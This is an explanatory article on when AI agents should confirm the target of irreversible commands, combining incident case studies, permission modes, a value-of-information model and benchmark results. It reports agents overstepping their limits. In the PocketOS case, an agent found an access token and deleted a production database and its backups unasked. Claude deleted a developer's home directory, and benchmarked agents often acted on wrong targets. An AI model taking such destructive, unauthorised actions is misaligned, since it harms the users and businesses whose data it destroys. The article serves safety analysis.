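# When AI agents should confirm the target of an irreversible command under time pressure

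## What it means to confirm the scope of a command

Confirming the scope of a command means checking, before acting, which object it applies to, in which environment, and how much of that object it affects. The check matters most for commands to delete, restart, send or shut down something, because the person who gave the command may be unable to undo the result. Air traffic controllers and resuscitation teams have routines for this check. It is now also a design problem for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks by running commands on real systems, often with nobody watching each step. A 2017 mistake at the software company GitLab illustrates most parts of the problem, although no AI was involved.

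### The GitLab outage

GitLab ran GitLab.com, a service for storing and working on code, on one primary database server, db1, with a second server, db2, standing by as a copy. On the evening of 31 January 2017, a surge of load made db2 fall so far behind that the copying stopped. To fix this, the team had to empty the data directory on db2 and copy everything again from db1. According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), an engineer emptied the directory on db2 and started the copy at around 23:00 UTC, but the copying program hung without any useful message. The team changed two database limits, restarted the database and traced what the program was doing, but it still hung. At about 23:30, an engineer guessed that the earlier attempts had left files behind and wiped the directory again, but did so on db1 by mistake. The engineer noticed within seconds and stopped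 the command. GitLab (2017) reported the next day that only some 4.5 GB of about 300 GB remained.

The site was down for about 18 hours. GitLab lost roughly six hours of database changes, which it estimated at 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. The code was stored elsewhere and survived. The daily backup job had been failing because it used the wrong version of the database software, and the mail server had rejected the warnings. The loss would have been larger if an engineer had not happened to take a snapshot by hand that afternoon for an unrelated test. GitLab used that snapshot to restore the site.

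Afterwards GitLab took snapshots every hour instead of every day, and planned to monitor its backups, test them automatically and make one person responsible for them. It also planned to change the shell prompt, the text at the start of each command line. GitLab's *Update PS1 across all hosts* proposed bold red for production (the live system) and yellow for staging (the copy used for tests), with a longer host name in place of a bare "db1". This would help an engineer tell the production db1 from the staging db1. It would probably have helped less on the night itself, because both servers belonged to production, so both prompts would have been red, and the old prompt already displayed the one character that separated db1 from db2. GitLab chose not to block dangerous commands, arguing that good recovery guards against many kinds of accident, not just the one a safer delete command would guard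 against.

Here, a command is any instruction that one party gives and another carries out, such as a sentence to a colleague or a line typed into a terminal. Its scope is everything it applies to, and its target is the particular object the person giving it has in mind. The engineer's target was db2, but the line typed at 23:30 acted on db1.

An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects with the time and resources available. Whether a command is irreversible therefore depends partly on the surrounding system. A recent backup makes deleting a database a nuisance rather than a disaster. At GitLab, the command looked the same with or without a backup, and the engineers learned whether they had one only when they went looking for it.

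Time pressure exists when waiting does harm. Users had been unable to post comments for part of that evening, and the site had no working standby. The engineer had meant to sign off for the night, and GitLab's first report mentions growing frustration. But checking the host name would have taken a few seconds. People can feel much more hurried than the harm from a short delay warrants, and only that harm is a reason to skip a check.

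Confirming the scope of a command means checking with the person who gave it that the scope is right. The engineer in this case had nobody to check with, having both given the command and carried it out. When an AI agent carries out a person's command, only the person knows which object they meant, and only the agent has access to the current state of the system.

### Three errors of scope

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) benchmark agents on server-maintenance tasks. In their view, the main danger is that an agent does something that looks reasonable but picks the wrong object, works in the wrong environment, or changes more than the user wanted.

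GitLab's deletion was a wrong-object error. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes the same kind of error by an agent in August 2026. The developer, Sebastien Guillemot, had asked Anthropic's model Claude for a script to clear out the temporary folders that agents leave behind. During a safety test of the script, the agent deleted Guillemot's own data, including a week's work. The article's headline attributes the deletion to a "variable collision", meaning that the variable specifying the command's target pointed somewhere else.

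In an environment error, a command acts on the counterpart of the intended object in another copy of the system. Ji and colleagues describe the PocketOS incident of 2026, in which an agent working on a staging task deleted a company's production database and its backups, disrupting the car-rental businesses that relied on it. The database was hosted by Railway. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the agent found an access token on the user's machine and sent the deletion request directly to Railway's API. Deletions made through the API took effect immediately and could not be undone, while those made through Railway's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours. Railway later recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to the API. Nobody had told the agent to delete a database; according to Abdelwahab, it decided to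 do so as a step towards fixing another problem. Scope errors can therefore come from intermediate commands the agent chooses itself as well as from the user's instructions.

The third error is acting on too much of the right object. On 28 February 2017 an engineer at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, meant to remove a few servers from one part of its storage service, S3. The engineer was authorised and was following an established procedure, but mistyped one input and removed more servers than intended. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* traces the outage to this removal, which took out capacity that two other subsystems needed. Both had to restart fully, and S3 returned to normal more than four hours after the command. The case is also close to a wrong-object error, because the extra servers supported other subsystems. AWS then changed the tool to remove capacity more slowly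 and to refuse any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum capacity.

The errors call for different safeguards. AWS's minimum would not have prevented GitLab's error, because the engineer wiped one server, as planned, but it was the wrong one. A red prompt for production helps distinguish production from other environments, but not one production server from another. Benchmark scores can also hide the difference between these errors. Ji and colleagues count a run as Wrong Target when the agent acts on an object other than the intended one. They count it as OverScope when the action exceeds the minimum the task required, which includes both using an over-broad command and acting in an area that belongs to a different owner. An environment error may therefore appear under OverScope, and one run can receive both labels.

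### Agents, harnesses and approval modes

An agent of this kind has two parts, a model and a harness, which is the software around the model. In the loop Ji and colleagues describe, the model proposes a shell command, a file edit or a request to another program. The harness runs the proposal and returns the result, and the model proposes the next step. Every change the agent makes passes through the harness, so the harness is a natural place to stop an action and ask a person.

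How often the coding agent Claude Code stops to ask for approval depends on its permission mode. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six. In Manual mode, the agent can only read without a prompt. Another mode also allows file edits and common file commands within the working directory. A planning mode lets the agent explore and propose changes but holds its edits until the user accepts a plan. In auto mode, a second model, a classifier, reviews most actions in the user's place. "Don't ask" blocks everything the user has not approved in advance, while "bypass permissions" runs nearly everything, and Anthropic recommends it only inside isolated containers and virtual machines. Even in that mode, a few actions still bring up a prompt, including attempts to delete a critical directory.

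Coding agents are moving towards fewer permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people who must click "approve" all day stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, auto mode became the default on several plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic says auto mode also nudges the model to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions rely on them. A user who turns off permission prompts may therefore also lose clarifying questions, which catch different mistakes.

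### Four kinds of check

People use "checking" for at least four different things.

An agent can run a read-only lookup without involving a person, such as printing the host name, listing the servers, or finding out what a storage volume is attached to. This usually takes seconds, and it would have been enough at GitLab and might have been enough at PocketOS. According to the AI Incident Database, when PocketOS's founder asked the agent to explain itself, it replied that it had guessed that deleting something in staging would leave production alone, and had not checked whether the two shared the volume. A model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of why it acted, but the lookup was missing from the run. Lookups can correct false beliefs about the system, but if two servers fit a person's description, repeating the search won't show which one the person meant.

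*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) formalises this division of labour. An action is licensed if every claim that the request rests on is settled, resolved or disclosed before the user loses the chance to object. A claim is settled if the agent's own observations establish it, as when a search that lists every match returns exactly one. It is resolved if the agent put it to the user as an open question and the user decided it, or explicitly authorised the action as it stood. It is disclosed if the agent told the user about it while the action could still be reversed. Disclosure is therefore unavailable for an irreversible action, so the agent has to settle the claim by looking or resolve it by asking. Once the agent has counted two candidates, it may ask without looking further. The paper cites an earlier form of this principle in a 1958 text of the American Law Institute, under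 which an agent who should notice conflicting readings of an instruction ordinarily has no authority to act on it.

A clarifying question is an open request for missing information, such as "Which node do you mean?" The experiments in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave models a tool for asking such questions, with instructions to use it when a task is ambiguous or lacks details. The prompt in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) sensibly tells agents to ask about the user's intent, and never about data that a tool can retrieve. Clarifying questions can settle what no lookup can, but people and agents ask them only when they are unsure. GitLab's engineer believed the session was on db2 and so had no reason to ask. Answering questions may also make people less careful afterwards. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants who had answered clarifying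 questions spent less time reviewing the model's response, saw less need to check it, and more readily accepted violations close to what the questions had covered.

In a readback, the agent states its own interpretation and waits for a yes, as in "I am about to erase all data on db1, the primary. Correct?" Air traffic control also uses readbacks. Because the agent does this even when it has no doubt, a readback can expose a confident error, provided that the person pays attention and knows the right answer. A readback fails if it only repeats the ambiguous words, because someone thinking of the other node will still say yes to "Wiping the stuck node." It also fails when the command does not do what the sentence says. Guillemot would surely have approved a plan to clear temporary folders, and the variable would still have pointed to the wrong place.

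An approval prompt comes from the harness, which holds the action until a person accepts it. A rule about the type of action triggers the prompt, so it appears even when the model is certain and would not have asked. But the prompt confirms scope only if the person who gave the command can recognise the scope in it. Often it shows just the command, which may not show its scope in a readable form. The request that Railway published, for example, consists of an instruction to delete a volume and an identifier that begins "3d2c42fb". It doesn't show whether the volume belongs to staging or production, so a careful reader could approve it without knowing which.

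### The stuck database node

The following example recurs in later sections. A company's service is down at night. The on-call AI agent is authorized to run commands on the servers, and the engineer in charge messages it, "wipe the stuck database node". The agent lists the nodes and finds two that an engineer might call stuck. One has stopped copying changes from the rest of the cluster, and the other accepts connections but never finishes a query. The engineer has already decided, based on a conversation the agent can't see, that one of them can be wiped. The other holds customer records that exist nowhere else. Every minute of the outage costs money, and the engineer is busy with other people and may be slow to reply.

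The lookup returned two candidates, so the target is still ambiguous. The agent can't rely on the harness to catch this. According to Anthropic, the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocks the deletion of stored data that the agent did not create during the session, unless the user named the resource or a more specific rule applies. Here, it is unclear whether "the stuck database node" names a resource. By default, the classifier also receives no results from the agent's tools, so the list of candidates never reaches it.

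The agent can ask which node the engineer means, or read back its best guess and wait. It could also take a holding action, a reversible step that limits the harm in the meantime, such as cutting both nodes off from traffic. Or it can pick one and wipe it. Whether asking is worth the delay depends on how likely the agent is to pick the wrong node, how valuable the lost records would be, and how long the engineer takes to answer.

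## When a confirmation is worth the delay

The agent with two stuck nodes has to weigh the cost of waiting for an answer against the loss it risks by not waiting. Six quantities are enough to make the comparison:

- p, the probability that the agent has the scope wrong
- L, the loss if it acts on the wrong scope
- r, the probability that a confirmation catches the error, if there is one
- d, the wait for an answer, in minutes
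- λ, the loss from each minute of waiting
- k, the cost of interrupting the person

### The break-even probability

If the agent acts at once, its expected loss is pL. If it confirms first, it pays λd for the wait and k for the interruption, whatever the answer turns out to be. It also keeps part of the original risk, because a hurried person may approve the wrong node, and that remaining risk is p(1 − r)L. Confirming is therefore better when

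λd + k + p(1 − r)L < pL

which simplifies to

prL > λd + k

The left side is the loss that a confirmation prevents on average, and the right side is what the confirmation costs. Dividing by rL gives the break-even probability of error:

p* = (λd + k) / (rL)

The agent should confirm above p* and act without asking below it. The derivation assumes that the agent can only act or ask, that a person who catches the error also supplies the right scope, and that nobody rejects a correct command.

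In an invented example for the stuck node, losing the customer records would cost $500,000 (L), the engineer would catch 90% of wrong targets (r), the outage costs $5,000 a minute, and an interruption costs $50. If the target is wrong, asking for confirmation saves an average of rL, or $450,000. If the engineer replies in 2 minutes, the wait and the interruption cost $10,050, so confirming is worth the delay when the chance of a wrong target is above p*, about 2.2%. If the reply takes 30 minutes, they cost $150,050 and p* is about 33%.

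By the same inequality, the longest wait worth accepting is (prL − k)/λ. If two nodes fit the description and the agent has no reason to favour either, p is 50% and it is worth waiting up to about 45 minutes for an answer. If other evidence lowers p to 10%, the limit is about 9 minutes, and at 1% it is less than one minute.

A threshold of 33% allows an agent to run a one-in-four risk of destroying records that exist nowhere else, which may look reckless. It assumes that the outage keeps costing $5,000 a minute for the whole half hour. If the agent could first take a holding action that cut this to $500 a minute, p* for the 30-minute wait would fall to about 3.3%. The threshold's accuracy depends on λ, which should include the harm that delay causes but not how hurried everyone feels.

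### Deadlines

In the term λd, every minute of delay adds the same loss. Where that is wrong, a general loss function C(d) can replace λd, so that p* = (C(d) + k)/(rL). *Time-Critical Action* (Horvitz and Seiver, 2013) draws on work in trauma care and at NASA's mission control to describe three common shapes for this function. In an urgent situation, the loss rises continuously with delay. With a deadline, the loss is negligible until a certain moment and then jumps. With an uncertain deadline, the decision maker knows only a probability distribution for the time of the jump.

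Suppose the outage still costs $5,000 a minute, but the healthy nodes will also run out of disk space after 10 minutes, which adds $300,000. This makes p* about 10% for a 9-minute wait but about 79% for an 11-minute wait, so in the second case the agent should ask only if its target is probably wrong. Reply times are also uncertain, so the agent should average the cost over the possible waits instead of using the cost of a typical one. If replies take 2 minutes on average but 5% arrive after the disk has filled, the deadline adds $15,000 to the $10,000 expected cost of the wait and raises p* from 2.2% to 5.6%.

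Delay can also weaken the case for acting. *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (2013) works through a decision in which the benefit of a correct action shrinks over time, so the probability needed to justify the action rises. If most customers have logged off by the time the engineer replies, wiping the right node helps fewer people, and the agent should be surer that it has the right one.

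### Looking before asking

A lookup can make a confirmation unnecessary. Suppose p is 10%, and the agent can cut it to 1% by spending 5 seconds reading the alert the engineer was responding to, which usually names a node. Five seconds of outage cost about $417. With a 2-minute reply time, the options compare as follows.

| What the agent does | Delay and interruption | Expected loss from a wrong wipe | Total |
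|---|---|---|---|
| Wipes at once | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Asks, then wipes | $10,050 | $5,000 | $15,050 |
| Reads the alert, then wipes | $417 | $5,000 | $5,417 |
| Reads the alert, asks, then wipes | $10,467 | $500 | $10,967 |

After reading the alert, the agent is below the 2.2% threshold and should act without asking. If it had skipped the lookup, it should have asked.

The lookup helps only because it can change which node the agent wipes. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026), which studies agents that act on stored information that may be outdated, proves the general result that a check does not change the average loss if the agent will take the same action whatever the check returns. Here, the alert prevents nine wrong wipes in every hundred by pointing to the other node in time. An agent that read the alert and wiped its first choice anyway would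 still be wrong 10% of the time.

Checking the alert can lower p because, unlike listing the nodes again, it can provide evidence of which node the engineer meant. If the alert names neither node, p stays near 10% and the agent should then ask.

### Acting, asking or declining

The inequality is a simple case of the value of information, a term decision theorists have used since the 1960s for how much better a decision is expected to turn out if the decision maker learns something first. Here that value is prL, and the information is worth getting if the delay causes a smaller loss than that.

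Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), applied the idea to software that acts on a user's behalf. His example is LookOut, a Microsoft system that read the user's open email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then open the calendar, ask whether the user wanted it, or do nothing. Horvitz assigns a utility to each outcome, such as opening the calendar for someone who did not want it. Each option's expected utility then changes linearly with the probability that the user wants the service, and the best option is the one with the highest expected utility. An unwanted question usually does less harm than an unwanted action, so asking is best at intermediate probabilities, while doing nothing is best at low ones and acting is best at high ones.

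Horvitz's threshold between asking and acting corresponds to 1 − p*. With the invented figures and a 2-minute wait, the agent should wipe the node without asking only if it is at least 97.8% sure of the target. LookOut could act with much less certainty, because a user could close an unwanted calendar window. Doing nothing also did little harm in LookOut's case, because the user could still schedule the meeting by hand, whereas the service stays down if an on-call agent does nothing.

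Declining matters again when the possible loss, L, is very large. At some point even a "yes" is not enough to justify the action, although in the simple inequality a larger L always strengthens the case for asking. Wang and colleagues prove that when a check is sometimes wrong, the best choice moves from proceeding, to checking, to declining without a check as the loss from an error grows. If checking is too burdensome, the best choice moves directly from proceeding to declining.

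In the stuck node example, if p is 10% and r is 0.9, a "yes" from the engineer still leaves a 1.1% chance that the target is wrong. With $500,000 at stake, the expected loss is about $5,500, which is worth accepting to end the outage. With $50 million at stake, it is about $550,000. If the company could restore service on new machines for $200,000, the agent should propose that instead, or find a more reliable check than one tired engineer's approval.

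### The rule in a working agent

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that makes this calculation before each question. The language model first assigns a probability to each thing the user might want. It then drafts a few closed questions, predicts how the user would answer each one, and re-estimates the probabilities under each possible answer. The agent uses these estimates to calculate how much each question is expected to improve the final decision. It asks the best question if the expected improvement exceeds a fixed penalty per question, and otherwise acts.

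Researchers tested a value-of-information agent with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing an animal, diagnosing a patient, recommending a flight and shopping online from a vague request. To vary the stakes between the two guessing games, they made a correct diagnosis earn ten times as much as a correct animal. In one pair of runs, a rival method that stopped at 90% confidence gave a wrong diagnosis after nine questions, while the value-of-information agent asked four more and got it right. In the animal game, the value-of-information agent stopped after eight questions with the right answer at 55% confidence, while the rival would have asked seventeen. The agent matched or beat the best rival in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the rivals' settings for each condition.

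Its results were weak when questions carried a high penalty, the condition closest to an outage. The table below gives Gemini's scores on the combined guessing games, where each question's penalty is subtracted from the score.

| Cost per question | Value-of-information agent | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never asks) |

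When the penalty for asking a question was highest, the agent did worse than one that never asked. It would have stopped asking if it had calculated correctly, so the model probably overestimated how much its questions would help. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals and less so for diagnoses. Their tasks had no time pressure or irreversible actions, and the penalty for a question stayed fixed during each task. The results support using the method for ordinary clarification, but they are weak evidence for using it during a database outage.

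*Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) describes a more recent system that treats irreversible actions separately. A trained controller chooses the agent's next type of move, such as "ask" or "commit to something irreversible", based on predicted utility. The utility includes one penalty for interaction and another for the chance that an irreversible action goes through without the required authorisation.

### Asking when the situation is unfamiliar

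Instead of estimating p for each command, an agent could ask whenever it meets a situation unlike those it already has guidance for. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies how far this can work. At each step, the agent meets a new situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Any step can bring a catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm, and the agent never observes how risky its actions were.

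The first result is that if the mentor's behaviour can be arbitrarily complicated, then in the worst case an agent must either ask the mentor constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. This holds even if the mentor could have avoided catastrophe with certainty.

The positive results also require that the mentor always answers and that the agent knows a set of possible policies that includes the mentor's. This set must be simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting where mistakes are recoverable. Both the positive and negative results assume what the paper calls local generalisation: if the mentor chose an action in one situation, that action is nearly as safe in a similar one, and the difference in safety shrinks as the situations become more similar.

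*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the positive result to agents that must also get useful work done. Before acting, the agent works out what it would do by default and finds the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor chose that action. If that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks the mentor. Otherwise it follows the default, though it occasionally asks at random to keep learning. The main theorem covers environments where the agent can never return from a bad state and nobody resets it. Over T steps, the number of questions and the agent's reward shortfall relative to the mentor both grow more slowly than T, so their per-step averages fall towards zero.

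The theorem shows that an agent can in principle learn safely by asking, but it is little help in an outage. The bound on the number of questions grows as T raised to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With ten dimensions and a million steps, that is about 530,000 questions, ignoring constant factors, or one at more than half of the steps. The theorem also assumes that the mentor replies instantly. It limits how many questions the agent asks but includes no penalty for waiting for an answer, so it has no equivalent of λd.

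Similarity is also hard to measure, and the paper states that its algorithm relies on measuring it perfectly. An agent with permission to wipe GitLab's db2 could easily have judged db1 to be a familiar case. A useful measure would have to rate the two as very different because db1 held the live data.

### Agents are bad at estimating p

An agent that applies the inequality needs a value for p, and language models tend to be overconfident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked three models to predict success on 100 programming tasks. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on 22% of them, but it estimated its chance of success at 99% on average before the work began and 77% when it reviewed the finished work. Newer models have since replaced all three, and success at programming is not the same as having the right target. But an agent that reported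 99% confidence in its targets would almost never ask for confirmation, because the threshold in the stuck-node example is 97.8%.

One reply is to correct the estimates against real outcomes. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that agents' confidence scores are useful for ranking cases, but can be used as probabilities only after such a correction. For one of Kaddour and colleagues' models, GPT-5.2 Codex, a standard correction cut the average gap between stated confidence and actual success from 42 percentage points to 1. But it did not fix the model's poor ability to distinguish tasks it would complete from tasks it would fail. Given one success and one failure, the model gave the success the higher score only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After correction, such a model would assign nearly the same probability to every task.

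Training may make an agent's confidence more reliable. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports that training an agent's confidence on whether its whole run succeeded produced a reliable early signal of the outcome. However, that signal predicts the outcome of the run, and the inequality requires a prediction about the next command. Without such training, the signal is weak. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) found that agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps taken so far.

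An agent can estimate p from more than its own confidence. If a search returns two matching nodes and nothing favours either, p is 50% however confident the agent is. Benchmarks and logs can also show how often agents get the scope wrong on similar commands. The estimate need not be precise, because the decision depends only on whether p is above or below p*. With a 2-minute wait, an agent that puts p at 20% when it is really 10% will still make the right choice.

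When no estimate of p can be trusted, the agent can use minimax regret, which means choosing the option whose worst possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. Asking wastes λd + k if the target is right, and acting without asking gives up an average saving of rL − (λd + k) if the target is wrong. The first regret is smaller when λd + k is less than half of rL, or equivalently when p* is below 50%. Under this rule, the agent should confirm even when the reply takes 30 minutes. The rule is very cautious because it in effect treats every command as having a 50% chance of a wrong target.

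*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same criterion to measure how much a missing fact matters to a plan. The four models tested uncovered 39–52% of the facts that changed the best plan, and 32–41% of similar-sounding facts that did not. So agents also have trouble recognising which questions are worth asking, and a better estimate of p would not fix that.

### Some losses have no agreed price

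The value of the customer records may be unknown. The people affected may also disagree about it, since the outage mostly harms the company, while much of the harm from losing the records falls on its customers.

A rough estimate of the loss is often enough. Rearranging the inequality shows that asking is worth the delay when the loss exceeds (λd + k)/(pr), which is about $112,000 with p at 10% and a 2-minute wait. The company only has to decide whether losing its records would be worse than losing $112,000, which is usually easy for records that exist nowhere else.

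For closer cases, someone should settle the values before the emergency. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), which extends Horvitz's approach to language-model agents, recommends either fixing the weights in advance or reporting each kind of cost in its own units. Horvitz let users set the two thresholds directly instead of specifying utilities, although he notes that any choice of thresholds implies some set of utilities. Wang and colleagues want hand-set losses documented and audited, because a mistake in them silently shifts the agent's threshold for going ahead.

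Some limits should not depend on the monetary value of what could be lost. Wang and colleagues' system does not proceed if the probability of serious harm exceeds a set limit, even when the expected loss looks acceptable. *Proactive Service Agents* rules out any external action when the agent does not know whether it is authorised, but still lets it ask. A hospital could reasonably apply such a limit to patient records without putting a dollar value on them.

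### Fixed rules against calculated ones

If p and L are both uncertain, a fixed rule may be better than a calculation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends always requiring approval for irreversible actions such as deleting files, sending emails and making purchases.

The best argument for a fixed rule is that the mistaken belief behind a wrong command also makes the estimate of p too low. GitLab's engineer was sure the session was on db2 and would have put the chance of error near zero. An estimate by the person or agent about to act is therefore least reliable when the target is wrong, which is when confirmation is most needed. The harness can enforce a fixed rule regardless of that estimate.

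Wang and colleagues' experiments show that such a rule can have drawbacks. They compared their calculated rule with always checking and never checking in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. The checks were automated queries, so no person had to reply.

| Policy | Harmful actions | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Never check | 19.0% | 35.5% |
| Always check | 6.3% | 11.0% |
| Calculated rule | 7.9% | 28.0% |

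Always checking was slightly safer than calculating, but the agent completed well under half as many tasks. In a second environment, ToolSandbox, always checking was less safe, with 23.7% of cases ending in a harmful action, compared with none under the calculated rule. The calculated rule was also more restrictive there, allowing an action in 44% of cases, compared with 63% under always checking. These rates count only the harms that the simulators model. The researchers had also calibrated the calculated rule's error estimates on data from each environment beforehand and, for ToolSandbox, fitted most of the rule's loss weights. An agent in an unfamiliar company would start without this calibration and fitting.

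Another invented example shows how accurate the calculation has to be. An agent receives 100 irreversible commands and has the scope wrong in five of them. The other figures come from the stuck-node example, with a 2-minute reply. If the agent uses a calculated rule and confirms only ten commands, it avoids 90 confirmations and saves about $904,000 compared with confirming every command. Each wrong command it doesn't confirm costs an extra $450,000 on average, because a confirmation would have caught nine in ten of these errors. The rule therefore barely saves money if it misses two of the five errors, and loses money if it misses three. With a 30-minute reply, avoiding the 90 confirmations saves about $13.5 million, so the rule saves money even if it misses all five.

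Two errors among 90 unconfirmed commands is a rate of 2.2%, which is p* for a 2-minute wait. The people running an agent can record how often its unconfirmed commands had the wrong scope and compare that rate with p*. If the rate is higher, they would do better to confirm everything. This test does not rely on the agent's confidence, but it takes a lot of data when errors are rare. For the most destructive commands, the data would have to come from simulations and near misses, because nobody should let errors happen in order to collect it.

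Most organisations should do the calculation in advance for each type of command and record the result as a fixed rule. When a person can reply within a couple of minutes and the data has no backup, p* is so low that "always confirm" is nearly always right. A long wait or a known deadline raises p* enough that the rule needs a written exception. Commands that are easy to undo should not require confirmation, because approval fatigue would lower r for the requests that matter.

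## How often AI agents guess the target

The rule requires an estimate of p, the probability of a wrong target, and an agent's own confidence is a poor source for it. Another source is benchmarks in which researchers give agents vague instructions in a simulated system and count how often the agents change the wrong thing. Ji and colleagues' UnderSpecBench is the closest published match to the case of the stuck database node.

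### Vague instructions in a fixed environment

UnderSpecBench has 69 families of tasks from software operations, such as deleting old branches of a code repository, rolling back a release or removing a process that keeps crashing. Each family is based on a documented incident, a published security flaw or the known behaviour of a tool. The tasks that destroy data are based on GitLab's 2017 deletion.

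Every family starts from one fully explicit instruction, which the researchers vary in three ways. The intended action has four levels of clarity. The target also has four, from a unique full name to a phrase like "the old one" that fits several objects. The blast radius has two levels, as the wording places the operation on either a contained system or a shared or production one. That makes 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each instruction, and 2,208 prompts in all. The simulated system and the correct action stay the same across all 32 versions, so any difference in behaviour comes from the wording.

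A program scores each run by comparing the system before and after. A run is a safe success if the agent took the intended action on the intended object and changed nothing else. It is an overstep if it counts as Wrong Target, OverScope or both. The table gives the results at the two ends of each scale, pooled over all the agents. The last three columns are percentages of the runs in which the agent acted.

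| Instruction | Agent acted | Safe success | Wrong Target | OverScope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target fully named | 70.9% | 67.9% | 9.6% | 31.4% |
| Target vaguest | 59.5% | 8.6% | 75.1% | 87.0% |
| Intent explicit | 72.3% | 50.9% | 31.9% | 47.3% |
| Intent vaguest | 58.5% | 29.4% | 50.4% | 66.3% |
| Small blast radius | 65.5% | 42.4% | 37.3% | 54.9% |
| Large blast radius | 64.0% | 43.0% | 37.6% | 54.3% |

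Vague targets did far more damage than vague intent. The agents became somewhat less willing to act as the target grew vaguer, but they still acted in about six out of ten runs, and three-quarters of those actions affected the wrong object. A random pick among four equally likely candidates would also be wrong 75% of the time. Ji and colleagues conclude from the logs that the agents could use the tools well, but inferred a plausible object from what they found nearby and acted on it.

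In the stuck-node example, the break-even error probability for a half-hour wait was about 33%, so an error rate of 75% justifies waiting even that long for an answer. The 9.6% error rate for a fully named target is also above the 2.2% threshold for a two-minute wait. But an agent that has the target's full name and still changes something else has probably made its mistake in the command, so reading back only the name would not reveal the error.

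The 75% figure comes from instructions that the researchers wrote to be ambiguous. It estimates what happens once an agent faces several candidate targets and acts anyway, and doesn't measure how often real users write such instructions.

### Acting less is not the same as acting better

Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of three models and three harnesses. The share of runs in which the agent overstepped depends heavily on which runs are counted.

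| Harness and model | Acted | Overstepped, of all runs | Overstepped, of acted runs | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 27.9% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 32.2% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 46.3% | 55.8% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 32.6% | 67.8% | 31.8% |

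The paper's abstract gives 55.8–67.8% as a share of all runs, but its text and data show that this is the share of runs in which the agent acted. The share of all runs is 27.0–46.3%, which is a better guide to how often one of these prompts ends in damage. The 55.8–67.8% range is closer to p, because it describes agents that have decided to go ahead.

DeepSeek-v4 almost never asked and acted in 83% of runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in around 40% and acted in about half. When they acted, the two models overstepped at nearly the same rate, so Haiku did less damage overall because it acted less often. If Haiku had been good at telling clear instructions from ambiguous ones, it would have asked about the ambiguous ones and overstepped much less often than DeepSeek when it acted.

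The results for Codex-5.1-mini are a second reason not to judge an agent by how often it asks. The model asked three times as often in its own developer's harness, Codex, as in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect this is because Codex gives it an explicit way to ask the user a question. But it succeeded safely less often in Codex (15.5% of runs against 25.3%) and acted on the wrong target slightly more often (24.3% against 20.3%). The extra questions mostly replaced dry runs and plans in which the model had stopped without asking anything, not wrong guesses.

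OverScope also varied with the type of system. It occurred in fewer than 38% of runs on tasks that change one self-contained object, such as a branch or a build file. The rate reached 59.8% on tasks that involve deployment and network traffic, and 77.2% on infrastructure and monitoring. Those tasks involve shared components, such as the rules that route traffic or decide which alerts to silence, so a change meant for one service can easily affect others. The on-call agent with two stuck nodes works on systems like these, so even after the engineer has told it which node to wipe, it could still choose a command that affects the rest of the cluster.

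### Why danger prompts no question

Under the rule, a larger possible loss lowers the break-even probability, so an agent should ask more readily about a production system than about a test copy. But the agents in UnderSpecBench acted almost as often when the blast radius was large (64.0% of runs) as when it was small (65.5%). Their behavior suggests they gave p a little weight and L almost none.

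Ji and colleagues attribute this to whether the agent has something specific to ask about. If the target is missing, the agent can see the candidates and ask an answerable question, such as which of two nodes to act on. A large blast radius is a warning, but the agent already knows the action and the object, so it has no missing detail to ask for. Vague intent falls between these cases. Haiku in Claude Code asked in 30% of runs when the intent was explicit and in 63% at the third level of vagueness, but in only 50% at the fourth, where the instruction said so little that the model could not identify a particular missing detail.

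An agent that has learned to ask only when information is missing will run a dangerous command without asking if the command looks complete. It could still read the command back first, and high stakes are a good reason to do so.

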